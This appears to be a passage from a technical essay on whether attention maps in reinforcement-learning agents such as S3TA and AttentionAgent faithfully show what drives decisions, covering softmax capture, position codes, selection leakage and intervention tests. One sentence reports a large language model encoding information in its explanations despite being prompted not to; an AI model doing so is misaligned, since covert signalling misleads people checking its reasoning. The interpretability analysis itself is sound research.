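In *Attention or memory?*, Bramlage and Cortese removed the agent's recurrent memory and had it attend to its last 32 observations, so attention served as its memory. Despite its title, the paper therefore doesn't measure how an agent divides work between attention and memory.

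In one test, this agent moved through a T-shaped maze where it could see only two cells in each direction. Rewards alternated between the top left and top right corners, so the agent had to walk in a figure of eight and remember which corner had held the last reward. It solved the task as consistently as an LSTM agent and learned slightly faster. All four attention heads highlighted the first sighting of the most recent reward, and two also highlighted earlier passes through the central corridor.

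Here the attention map does show a past cause, but only within the last 32 steps, because the network receives nothing older. When the agent took so long that the last reward dropped out of this window, it chose left or right at random, which is good evidence that the choice depended on observing that reward.

However, the brightest observation was not enough by itself. When Bramlage and Cortese replaced every observation that had no reward event with a random one of the same kind, the trained agent could no longer solve the maze. They conclude that it also needed a broader memory of where it had been. The agent may have failed partly because the scrambled histories were unlike anything in its training. A new agent trained on such histories eventually learned to act effectively, possibly by using the time between rewards.

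### How long a window of maps must be

A defender of S3TA's maps could borrow this idea and show the maps for the last several steps together with the current one. In the oxygen example, seven steps would be enough to include the gauge. But it is hard to know in advance how many steps to show.

In an agent without recurrence, the input window limits how far back a decision can directly depend on observations. DQN receives four frames, so nothing older can influence it directly. S3TA's LSTM has no such fixed limit. Mott and colleagues train it on sequences of 50 steps, or about 3.3 seconds of play, but an LSTM that has learned to retain information for 40 steps may retain it for much longer. In the mazes in *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), the agent needs a clue from the start to choose correctly at the end. A fixed window has to cover 16 steps in a maze of length 16, and longer mazes need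 longer windows. An agent that learned which observations to keep needed room for only two, whatever the length of the maze.

Researchers can also measure the window, meaning how many recent frames the action depends on. *MemJev* (2026), a robot-control model with recurrent visual memory, includes a test that clears the memory at every decision and rebuilds it from the last eight frames. Accuracy fell when the relevant evidence was older than that. Repeating the test on S3TA with increasingly long histories would show when adding earlier frames stops changing the action. The test would have to reset both the ConvLSTM and the policy LSTM. It could overestimate the window, because a memory rebuilt from a blank state may differ from those the network had during training.

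A longer window makes the cumulative claim more likely to be true but less informative. If each of S3TA's four heads highlighted five new cells at every step, the maps would cover all 540 cells after 27 steps, or 1.8 seconds. Coverage would grow more slowly in practice because heads revisit the same places, but over a long enough window, the cells attended at some time may include nearly the whole screen.

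The window also doesn't show which earlier observations mattered. An agent may attend to the gauge dozens of times before one reading makes it surface. *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) found that agents with memory assign value to irrelevant history, which can then corrupt their recurrent state, so a viewer can't safely pick out the observations that seem relevant. Inspecting the memory might not identify the ones that mattered either, since *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) deliberately leaked information to its agents and found no reliable sign of the leak in their memory. A more direct test would be to replay a recorded game to S3TA, change the gauge in a single earlier frame, and check whether the submarine still surfaces.

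## Position codes in soft attention

S3TA's softmax violates premise 4, that the choice of positions reveals nothing beyond the content found there. How much this matters depends on how much information the policy can get from the choice. S3TA's policy can get a lot, because every answer vector encodes where the head attended.

### The shape of the map inside the answer

Summing over the grid discards location, and Nikulin and colleagues suspected that this loss had hurt their own agents. If S3TA added up only the content of its cells, a head attending equally to a ball on the left and an enemy on the right would return the same answer after the two swapped places. Mott and colleagues say the vision core can supply only limited information about absolute position because it is convolutional.

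The spatial basis supplies the missing information. The head multiplies its 64 fixed channels by the attention weights and sums them over the grid, as it does with the content channels. For the channel with frequencies $u$ and $v$, the answer contains

$$a_{(u,v)} = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

The attention map $A$ is the only term on the right-hand side that can vary from frame to frame. The result measures how well the map matches one wave pattern. The last 64 numbers of each answer measure this for 64 patterns, some of which use sines instead of cosines. The policy's input always includes these 64 numbers, whatever the query is.

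If a head puts all its weight on one cell, the 64 numbers are that cell's code, and the policy can recover the cell's exact position. For a more complicated attention map, the numbers give only a coarse description, since 64 numbers can't determine 540 weights. If the four frequencies are 1 to 4, the finest wave across the screen repeats every 10 columns, or 80 pixels, and much smaller details mostly disappear.

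Even so, the policy can distinguish simple attention patterns. For example, a head might split its attention evenly between columns 5 and 15 of the 20-column grid, or put it all on column 10. The frequency-1 cosine averages zero in both cases, but the frequency-2 cosine averages zero for the two columns and −1 for the single column, so the policy can tell them apart.

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) describes a robot arm that performs tasks such as placing a cap on a bottle, using only positions from the camera image and readings of the arm's configuration. The network computes 32 feature maps, applies a softmax to each, and uses the resulting weights to average the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The motor layers compute torques from these 64 averages and the configuration readings.

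The spatial channels describe a map that a viewer can also see, so they don't hide anything by themselves. But content elsewhere on the screen helps determine the map's shape, which is the problem for premise 4.

### How a nearly ignored cell can move the answer

Number the cells with a single index and let $\ell_j$ be the score of cell $j$ before the softmax. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the derivatives of the weights. When $\ell_j$ rises, the weight of cell $j$ grows at the rate $A_j(1-A_j)$, and the weight of every other cell $k$ shrinks at the rate $A_kA_j$. Adding up the effects on the answer gives

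$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \ell_j} = A_j(1-A_j)V_j - \sum_{k\neq j} A_kA_jV_k = A_j\,(V_j - a)$$

The answer moves towards the value at cell $j$ at a speed proportional to the cell's weight. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives an expression of the same form, a weight times a difference from the weighted average, for how training adjusts attention scores.

The effect disappears if $V_j$ equals $a$. Edin and colleagues found a version of this in language models and call it attention self-repair. If two positions with equal weights hold the same value, suppressing either one changes nothing, because the softmax moves the suppressed position's weight to the other. In S3TA, two identical enemies could have this effect in the content channels. The spatial channels would still change, because the enemies are in cells with different codes.

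The factor $A_j$ suggests that dark cells hardly matter, but the derivative describes only very small changes. If the score of cell $j$ rises by $d$ and the other scores stay the same, the new weight and answer are

$$A_j' = \frac{A_j e^{d}}{1 - A_j + A_j e^{d}}, \qquad a' = a + \frac{A_j' - A_j}{1 - A_j}\,(V_j - a)$$

(The second formula assumes that $V_j$ doesn't change, which is always true in the spatial channels.)

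The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. In the earlier example of a focused head, the ball's cell had a weight of 0.9 and each dark cell about 0.00019, a gap of 8.5 in score. New content that raised a dark cell's score by 8.5 would give it the same weight as the ball's cell.

S3TA could plausibly produce such a rise. A key has eight content channels, and in a standard ConvLSTM each lies between −1 and 1, so a change in content can alter it by up to 2. If the query's eight content numbers have an average size of 0.53, the score can change by up to 2 × 8 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5. The design sets no such limit on the query's numbers.

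A dark cell can therefore affect the answer far more through its key than through its value. While its weight stays at 0.00019, its value can barely change the answer, but if its key changes to match the query, the cell can replace most of the answer.

The ball's weight falls at the same time because all 540 cells share the softmax denominator. Oosterhuis and colleagues rule out this kind of normalizing term because it depends on unselected features.

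### An example with four cells

Suppose a head searches a row of four cells for enemies. Cell 1 contains a distant enemy and the others are empty. A nearer enemy, which matches the query better, then appears in cell 4. The position code is a single cosine channel, $\cos(\pi j/4)$, with $j$ running from 0 to 3.

| Cell | Position code | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
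| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.980 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.007 | 8 | 0.952 |

Before the change, the position channel of the answer is 0.98, close to the code for cell 1. Afterwards it is −0.63, close to the code for cell 4. A cell with less than 1% of the attention has changed the reported position from one end of the row to the other.

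A sensitivity test on the first frame would have greatly underestimated the effect of raising cell 4's score by 8. The derivative of the channel with respect to that score is 0.0066 × (−0.71 − 0.98) ≈ −0.011, which implies a change of about −0.09. The channel actually changes by −1.61, 18 times as much.

If the second enemy matched only as well as the first, each would get almost half the weight and the channel would be 0.15. A single enemy near the middle of the row would give about the same value. A policy with only this channel could therefore respond as if an enemy were near the middle, even though the attention map correctly showed two spots at the ends. S3TA's higher frequencies help prevent this confusion.

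### "What" and "where" queries

Not every head is equally open to this kind of capture. An S3TA score is the sum of a content part and a location part:

$$\ell_{i,j} = \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l\,K_{i,j,l}}_{\text{what}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{8+l}\,S_{i,j,l}}_{\text{where}}$$

If the query's content numbers are all zero, the query is purely "where". The weights then depend only on the query and the fixed spatial basis, not on the current frame. The choice of cells therefore carries no information about the frame, and premise 4 holds for that head at that step. The spatial channels of the answer also add no information, because the policy already receives the query.

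With a purely "what" query, the content of the grid determines the entire attention map. Premise 4 fails most clearly here, because attention can go to any cell with the right content.

A mixed query restricts which cells can draw most of the attention. Suppose the location part lowers the score of every cell outside the top left corner by 10, and an enemy raises the score of its cell by 8. An enemy in the corner then draws most of the attention, but a cell with an enemy elsewhere still scores 2 less than an empty cell in the corner.

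Mott and colleagues separate the two parts by subtracting "where" from "what" at each cell. They cap the difference at ±log 10, which corresponds to a factor of 10 after the exponential, and multiply it by the attention weight. Red marks cells where content dominates, blue where location dominates, and white where the two are balanced.

They show the result for three of the four heads in Enduro, a racing game. One head scans the horizon with a query that mixes "what" and "where", then switches to "what" when it starts tracking a car. Another attends to the area in front of the player's car, mostly with a "where" query. The third follows the player's car and the score, mostly with "what".

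These colours can be misleading, because adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. Suppose the content part is 12 at every cell, while the location part is 9 at one cell and 0 at the rest. Location alone puts 94% of the attention on that cell, but the cell is coloured fully red because the difference there, 12 − 9 = 3, is above the cap. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing the two would fix this. The Enduro heads may well work the way their colours suggest, but the colours are weaker evidence of that than they seem.

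The content part may also contain the limited location information that the vision core can produce. Still, content and position are easier to separate in S3TA than in many current language models. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, study the rotary position code that Llama 3, Qwen3 and others use. This code rotates keys and queries by an angle that depends on position, but their content also shifts the angle at which they match best. The distance at which a head attends most strongly therefore depends on content as well, and a simple subtraction can't separate the two.

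The mixing also affects performance. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained small models to find a character in a string at a given distance from another character, such as three places to the left of a "z". Accuracy was 11% with the rotary code and 95% with their version, which keeps content out of the angle.

### Trip wires and information from absence

The Enduro head that watches the road ahead also acts as a trip wire, like the spots beside the ship in Space Invaders. When a bullet crosses one of those spots, the agent moves the other way. According to Mott and colleagues, the agent learns how much time it needs to react and places the spot far enough from the player.

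Until the bullet arrives, the useful information is that the spot is empty. A "where" query can obtain this information without breaking premise 4. The query fixes the spot, and the content channels describe empty space until the bullet arrives, when they change. The map correctly shows where the information comes from, but a viewer has to infer that the agent is responding to the spot being empty.

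Many explanation methods handle absence worse. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. They trained a small classifier to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, a standard attribution method highlighted the pixels of other colours, because it can highlight only what is in the image.

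They also tested larger image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch into a random corner. In VGG19, a random patch lowered the mean activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen to suppress the unit lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the random patch lowered it from 0.18 to 0.16, and the suppressing patch lowered it to 0.03. Units that respond to absence therefore seem to be common, and researchers can find them by inserting the missing object.

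This supports Mott and colleagues' complaint that saliency maps can't reveal decisions based on absent objects. But their attention maps solve the problem only when the agent checks one particular place. A "what" query for enemies covers the whole screen, and if there are none, the softmax still distributes its full weight across the screen.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for sequence models that must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other position. A single-layer softmax model can make its error vanish only if it puts nearly all its attention on one fixed token at positions without a trigger. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, solved the task without doing this. The theorem doesn't apply directly to S3TA, where the queries come from memory, but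 S3TA's weights must also add up to one.

An S3TA head could likewise learn to attend to a default cell in frames with no match. The spatial channels would then encode that cell's position, and the policy could learn that this position means "no enemy anywhere". The attention map would show a bright spot on scenery, even though the information came from the other 539 cells.

Mott and colleagues report that the agents often attend to the score display, and attribute this to its importance for the value estimate. That is plausible, but the attention would look the same if the display were only a default cell. Changing the displayed score could help distinguish the two explanations, since the digits at a default cell shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour.

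### Whether captured attention is hidden

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) measured how far attention can move in a robot policy, π0, on the task of picking up a black bowl. They tracked how the word "bowl" in the instruction distributed its attention over the wrist camera's image. A region irrelevant to the task received 1.7% of this attention, compared with the 3.5% expected from its size alone. When the region's content changed, its share rose to between 28% and 33% over three early steps. These figures are averages over the model's layers and heads from a single task.

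S3TA's own architecture can behave similarly. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to classify photographs. In one example, altered branches in the background drew some of the four heads away from the main object while the others stayed on it, and the model mislabelled the image. The paper gives no count of how often this happens.

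A defender of attention maps can reply that all of this is visible in the map, which highlights any region that captures attention. The measurement on the robot policy supports this reply, since Tae and Lee detected the capture by reading the attention weights.

The reply is right about the frame in which attention is captured, but not about the frame before it, as with the empty corner in the imaginary ball game. In the four-cell example, the first map does not distinguish cell 4, whose emptiness matters, from a cell that could never capture attention.

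The query contains some of the missing information. A researcher could store the keys that known objects produce, score them against the current query at every location, and map where the head would attend to each object. The map would show which objects would draw attention if they appeared, as well as which ones draw it now. The scores would have to include the location term, since a head that mixes content and location may attend to an enemy in one corner and not in another.

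Zoran and colleagues, who include three of S3TA's original designers, also describe the bottleneck differently from the 2019 agent paper. They write that it makes the model's decision "depend on potentially large extents of the image", because an attention map can be broad and change from step to step. They present this as an advantage because it makes a small local change less likely to mislead the model.

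A visible bright spot can also mislead if the decision depends on its position rather than its content. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, a selector can encode the label by picking a single feature. S3TA has 540 cells and at most 18 actions, so one head's choice of a single cell could carry $\log_2 540 \approx 9.1$ bits, more than twice the number needed to specify an action.

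There is no evidence that S3TA uses such a code, and there is some evidence against it. S3TA attends mostly to the player, enemies and power-ups, whereas an arbitrary code could just as well use empty corners. Training is also less likely to produce such a code in S3TA, because its policy receives the content of the chosen cells along with their positions, while AttentionAgent's controller receives only coordinates.

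## Patch positions as a message in hard attention

AttentionAgent's controller gets information about the current frame only from which ten patches the attention module selected. If this selection carries any information beyond the content at those positions, premise 4 fails.

### How unselected patches vote

All 529 patches contribute to the scores that determine which ten the agent keeps, so 98% of the contributions come from the 519 patches that are not selected. An unselected patch can enter the top ten if its content changes, as in the example of the fireball in the eleventh patch. It can also affect which other patches are selected, even if it never comes close to being selected itself.

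For example, suppose a frame has five patches and the agent keeps one. Patches A and B are the serious candidates, and the other three show the ground. A patch of grass gives 0.6 of its vote to A and 0.3 to B, while a patch of sand gives 0.3 to A and 0.6 to B. A and B each give 0.45 to A and 0.45 to B. The rest of each vote goes to the ground patches.

| Ground | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for the ground | Selected |
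|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grass | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | A |
| One grass, two sand | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | B |

The pixels of A and B are the same in both frames, but the selection moves from A to B. This violates the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derived for a selector without leakage. The violation is also harder to notice than captured attention in S3TA, because a cell that captures an S3TA head becomes bright on the map, whereas the ground patches here are dark in both frames.

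A successor to AttentionAgent may contain a real case. Pinto (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the fixed patches with "proto-objects", which are connected regions of similar colour. A CarRacing frame has about 13 on average. The agent ranks them by votes, as AttentionAgent does, but passes on only the centre of mass of the top one. It usually selects the smaller of the grass regions beside the road. Pinto suggests that the red markings at sharp bends strengthen this choice by adding votes for the grass next to them. The markings would then help steer the car even though the map highlighted only grass. Pinto doesn't report removing the markings to check this.

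### How much ten positions can carry

AttentionAgent sorts the winning patches by rank before it passes on their coordinates, so the order can carry information too. The number of ordered choices of 10 patches from 529 gives the capacity per frame:

$$\log_2\left(529 \times 528 \times \dots \times 520\right) \approx 90 \text{ bits}$$

If the controller ignores the order, each set of ten counts once instead of 10! = 3,628,800 times. This subtracts about 22 bits and leaves 69.

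An action in DoomTakeCover requires far less. The agent can move left, move right or stand still, which takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. Even a single patch position could carry $\log_2 529 \approx 9$ bits, so an agent that kept only one patch would still have more than enough capacity to name the action. (CarRacing has continuous steering, acceleration and braking, so its actions have no such low limit.)

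These capacities are calculated upper bounds. The agent would reach 90 bits only if every ordered choice of ten patches were equally likely, and real frames make nearly all of them impossible. Neighbouring patches overlap and look alike, so the selected patches probably cluster. The capacity also includes information that premise 4 allows. For example, if a selected patch contains a fireball, its coordinates give the controller the fireball's location, which is information about the content at that position. The calculation shows that the channel could also carry other information, but not that the agent uses it to do so.

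### Scores in altered scenes

Tang and colleagues tested trained agents in altered versions of both games for 100 episodes per version, without further training. They ran the same tests on an earlier agent, called a world model, whose controller receives a compressed description of the whole frame. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations.

| Game | Change | AttentionAgent | World-model agent |
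|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | None | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 |
| CarRacing | Road and grass colours shifted | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 |
| CarRacing | Black bars at both sides | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 |
| CarRacing | Red blob near the car | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 |
| DoomTakeCover | None | 1,125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 |
| DoomTakeCover | Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 |
| DoomTakeCover | New floor texture | 1,120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 |
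| DoomTakeCover | Blue sign with text | 1,035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 |

The bottleneck explains much of this robustness. If attention selects the same ten patches in the same order, the controller receives the same twenty numbers, however much the floor or the sky has changed. The world-model controller lacks this protection because the description it receives covers everything in the frame.

The results don't rule out an effect from unselected content, though. AttentionAgent's three drops in CarRacing are small, but each is about three to four times its standard error, so they are unlikely to be chance. The bars also hide part of the view, and the colour shift changes the attended patches too, so voting may not be the cause. The DoomTakeCover scores vary so much that a drop is probable only with the higher walls.

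Tang and colleagues also chose changes that left the task intact. They acknowledge that these changes suit attention-based methods and didn't alter the objects of interest.

The agent's behaviour did change completely when Tang and colleagues added a fake lane of a slightly different colour next to the real one. The selected patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove there. The controller received only the patches' coordinates, so it couldn't tell the two lanes apart. It relies on what Pinto calls an implicit "agreement" that the attention module will keep selecting the same kinds of content.

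Tang and colleagues provide some evidence for such an agreement. Across 20 test episodes, the patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at bends in CarRacing and fire in DoomTakeCover. Patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless.

The attention map was partly successful in the fake-lane case, because anyone watching it could see at once why the car had left the road. But the maps from before the lane was added did not show that the grass next to the road mattered. Painting a lane onto that grass changed the agent's action, so its decision had depended on there being no second lane.

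### The status panel

Tang and colleagues guess that the patches on Doom's status panel serve as distance anchors, but the controller doesn't need to receive those patches' coordinates in every frame. The panel never moves on the screen, so the coordinates are constants. The distance from a fireball to a panel patch therefore varies only with the fireball's coordinates, and an LSTM can learn the constants as part of its biases.

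The panel may instead fill leftover places in the selection. AttentionAgent has to select ten patches even when the screen holds only one small fireball. If panel patches take the remaining places, the controller can use their number to detect how little else is on the screen. The map would show bright patches on the panel, although the useful information was that the rest of the room was nearly empty.

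Pinto mentions a similar effect in Doom, where the attention module selects regions of wall when there are no projectiles on the screen, and the controller has to learn to discard them. Like the anchors, this idea has not been tested for AttentionAgent. A simple first check would be to compare the number of panel patches in frames with few fireballs and frames with many.

### Driving on a background of noise

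The clearest evidence against premise 4 is a test that Tang and colleagues present as a limitation of their agent. They replaced the grass in CarRacing with random noise. An agent trained on the normal game scored −58 ± 12 and attended only to the noise. Background videos also disrupted the agent. In one, it attended to a cat's white belly instead of the road.

They then trained new agents from scratch on the noisy version, with different numbers of selected patches $K$. These agents also attended only to noise and never to the road, but they could drive:

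| Selected patches | Score | Approximate share of the track covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 | 55% |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 | 68% |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 | 76% |

(The last column follows from the scoring rule. A full lap earns 1,000 points, and each of up to 1,000 steps costs 0.1. The calculation assumes that episodes run to the end.)

The noise's pixels are random and useless for driving, but its location is informative because it covers the ground and not the road. In the online version of their paper, Tang and colleagues write that the controller appears to learn to avoid the attended locations. Tang and Ha suggest more specifically that it estimates the lane's position from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen.

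An example shows how this could work. Suppose the road bends left, so that it covers 30% of the left half of the screen and 10% of the right half. Noise fills the other 70% and 90%. If the ten winners are a random sample of the noise patches, the expected number on the left is

$$10 \times \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.9} \approx 4.4$$

and 5.6 land on the right. The controller can then steer towards the side with fewer patches.

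One frame is weak evidence, because the number of patches on the left varies by about 1.6 by chance alone. But the controller has a memory, and if the winners change from frame to frame, it can average over several frames. More patches per frame help in the same way. The difference from an even split is 0.28 standard deviations with 5 patches, 0.40 with 10 and 0.56 with 20.

The scores rise in the same order, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Each additional patch also gives the controller 128 more parameters, and Tang and colleagues report only one score for each value of $K$.

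The attention never settles on the road, and the explanation for this is also an interpretation. Each patch's key and query are linear functions of its pixels, so random pixels produce a wide range of keys and queries. Among hundreds of noise patches, a few will probably receive more votes than any patch of smooth grey road.

It is therefore uncertain how the agents find the road, but the patch positions almost certainly carry information about it. CarRacing generates a new track for every episode, so a memorized sequence of actions wouldn't work, and the controller receives nothing about the frame except coordinates. Tang and colleagues don't report how well an agent with no view of the screen would do, but such an agent seems very unlikely to cover two thirds of an unfamiliar winding track.

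The position of the road affects the steering even though the agent does not attend to the road, which is selection leakage as defined earlier. The controller gets no information from the content of the bright patches. Someone who took these maps as a record of what the agent used would wrongly conclude that it drives by looking at noise and ignores the road.

Pinto's agent shows that steering by what surrounds the road can work very well. It scored 910 using only the centre of the smaller grass region, which usually lies in the direction of the next bend. AttentionAgent scored 889 when Pinto retrained it with the same reduced training budget. The shape of the grass region depends on where the road runs, so the region's centre carries information about the road even though the map highlights only grass.

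### Naming a digit with one pixel

In CarRacing, patch positions carry information because of how the scene is laid out. A selector can also use positions as an arbitrary code, as Jethani and colleagues showed with image classifiers. They trained a selector to pick pixels from a handwritten digit, together with a predictor that had to name the digit from only those pixels. For each method, they looked for the fewest pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of a model that used the whole image, which reached 97.8%. A method called L2X needed only one pixel, with which it classified digits at 96.0% accuracy.

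One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. An image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to a separate model trained without the selector, accuracy fell to 11.4%, barely above chance.

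The accuracy of two other jointly trained methods also fell in this test, from about 93% to between 50% and 57%. In one of them, the selector signaled a 1 or a 7 by picking only a few pixels or none.

As mentioned earlier, a single feature is enough to encode the label if the input fully determines it and there are at least as many features as classes. Jethani and colleagues also prove that training can favour such a code. If each additional selected feature carries a penalty, an optimal selector picks at most one feature per example. The proof has three steps:

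1. The selector works out the label from the full input.
2. It assigns a different feature to each class and picks the feature for the class it has found.
3. The predictor learns which feature stands for which class, so it is always right. Picking more features would add to the penalty without improving accuracy.

Another lemma covers inputs that don't fully determine the label. The selector can then encode a forecast, such as an 80% chance of rain, because each selection can stand for a different set of probabilities. A selector that picks at most two of 784 pixels has 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721 possible selections.

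### How far this applies to AttentionAgent

Like these classifiers, AttentionAgent trains its attention module and controller together and limits what the controller receives. Its controller receives even less than their predictors did, since it gets no pixel values. But the lemmas don't apply directly, because AttentionAgent always selects ten patches and has no penalty that would favour fewer.

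AttentionAgent's selector is also much less capable than the selectors in the digit experiment. Those had three hidden layers, whereas AttentionAgent's attention module has only two small linear maps and the vote. The module also has no memory, so only the controller can use earlier frames.

The attention module also has no positional encoding. The votes for a patch depend on its own pixels and those of all the other patches, but not on where any of them are. Shuffling the patches wouldn't change how many votes each one receives. The module can therefore select patches only by their appearance, so it can't use the top left patch as an arbitrary signal for "move left".

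This rules out the kind of code L2X used, in which any pixel can stand for any digit, but not signals that depend on appearance. Doom's status panel looks much the same in every frame and stays in the same place, so an agent could select it as a fixed signal. The noise agents also didn't need an arbitrary code, because the layout of the scene gave the positions their meaning.

Codes as extreme as the one-pixel case may be rare, but weaker ones also appear in text classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied classifiers that select some words of a text and predict its label from those words. They trained another model to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles with four topics, the guesses were right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. On film reviews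 with two possible labels, they were right 54% to 69% of the time.

The lower figure in each range comes from a method that trains the selector and predictor separately, so joint training is probably not the only cause. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for a sentiment task, even though they had prompted the model to avoid it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that their result proves only that nothing prevents the predictor from using the pattern, not that it does so. This question doesn't arise for AttentionAgent, because its controller receives only the positions.

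### Features that decide the branch

A selector can also leave out an important input, like the troponin level in the chest pain example, without using an arbitrary code. Jethani and colleagues give a second example with eleven features. The label depends on features 1 to 8 if $x_{11}$ is zero or more, and on features 4 to 10 if $x_{11}$ is negative. The selector checks $x_{11}$ and passes on only the relevant group. The predictor can infer from the group which rule applies, so it never needs $x_{11}$.

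They prove that training favours this too. Their lemma covers any process that works like a decision tree, where each branch ends in a different set of features. Control flow features serve only to choose the branch. A selector that leaves them out allows the same perfect use of the data as one that passes on everything relevant, but it selects fewer features and so incurs a smaller penalty.

In tests on three artificial datasets with such a feature, three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case. According to the lemma, they should never have selected it. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete training or to settings that allowed more features than necessary.

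The voters in AttentionAgent can play the same role as $x_{11}$. In the example with grass and sand, the ground determines whether the controller receives the position of A or B, but the ground itself is never selected. The lemma doesn't prove that AttentionAgent will learn such a rule, because AttentionAgent has no penalty on selection. But the agent selects only ten patches, and it gains nothing by selecting one whose only role is to influence the vote.

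### What the controller received and what the decision depended on

A defender of AttentionAgent can object that none of this is leakage, because the design is meant to pass this information to the controller. The designers state openly that the controller receives coordinates, and the agent works only because those coordinates are informative.

The objection is right about the ordinary case. When a selected patch contains a fireball, the controller can use the patch's position to infer that a fireball is there. The map shows both the spot and the fireball, so premise 4 holds for that information. In the noise test, however, the positions carry information about the road, which lies elsewhere. The positions are an intended channel in both cases, but in the noise test that channel leaks information about content that the map leaves dark.

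It helps to write the agent as two functions. Let $g$ be the attention module, which turns the frame $X_t$ into ten ranked positions $P_t$, and let $h$ be the controller:

$$P_t = g(X_t), \qquad \text{action}_t = h(P_1, P_2, \dots, P_t)$$

Tang and colleagues' map shows $P_t$, with higher-ranked patches drawn whiter, so it includes everything the controller received from the current frame, even the ranks. But the decision depends on the frame through both $h$ and $g$, and $g$ processes all 529 patches. Tang and Ha's claim that the agent decides "solely on these patches" is therefore roughly true of the controller, if patches from earlier frames count, but false of the agent as a whole.

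Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same gap in research on text classifiers, where researchers call a highlight faithful if the highlighted words were provably the predictor's only input. They argue that this standard is too weak, because a selector can decide using one passage and then pass the predictor a different passage that leads it to the same answer. The highlight still correctly records what the predictor received, but it omits the passage that the selector used to decide.

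A controller can also receive something and not use it. Pinto's one-object agent for Doom removes the fireballs from the image before it selects anything. It tracks the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the spot where the agent is standing when they fire. The agent scored 931, and the retrained AttentionAgent, which attends to fireballs, scored 959, a difference well within chance.

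Pinto suggests that AttentionAgent's controller might also rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireball coordinates. If so, the bright patches on fireballs would contribute little to the agent's survival, even though they look like the most convincing part of its maps. This is a conjecture, because two agents can reach similar scores in different ways. A version of Pinto's agent that selects ten objects scored 1,193 and appeared to react more to fireballs.

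## Testing whether unattended regions affect the decision

An intervention test changes part of the input or of the computation and records whether the action changes. This gives better evidence than an attention map, which can't show what the policy did with the information it received. But each test covers only some of the routes by which hidden content can reach the decision, so a negative result doesn't rule out the others.

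### The fish in Seaquest

Mott and colleagues added the fish described earlier to check that their agent was not just repeating memorized patterns. The fish entered from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attacked it, and they conclude from this that attended content directly influences the agent's action rather than merely correlating with it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment also counts against the stronger claim about dark regions. Without the fish, the attention map would presumably have been dark at that spot. The action changed when the fish appeared there, so under intervention it depended on whether that patch of water was empty. The original map didn't show this dependence.

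The experiment can't show how the fish affected the decision, because the fish changed the values of nearby cells, the attention weights of the whole grid and the memory of the vision core at the same time. The experiment also tested only one kind of object, which the agent had already learned to shoot. Detecting a policy that responded to the number of bricks in Breakout, for example, would require a different edit.

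### Why blur maps agree with attention maps

The second check compared S3TA's attention maps with blur-based saliency maps in Ms. Pacman. The method comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which blends a blurred copy $B$ of the frame $X$ into the original around one point:

$$X' = X \odot (1-M) + B \odot M$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a bell-shaped mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels on an 80 by 80 frame.

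Mott and colleagues made one map for the policy and another for the value estimate. The policy map was brightest around Pac-Man and matched one attention head. The value map matched a different head, which scans the corridors ahead. Attention to those corridors therefore seems to have contributed more to the predicted score than to the next move. Even a region that gets a lot of attention may thus have little effect on the action.

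The agreement between the maps is weaker evidence than it seems, because S3TA's architecture makes it likely. Suppose a blur changes the value at cell $j$ by a small amount $\Delta V_j$ and its attention score by $\Delta \ell_j$. The answer then changes by approximately

$$\Delta a \approx A_j\big(\Delta V_j + \Delta \ell_j\,(V_j - a)\big)$$

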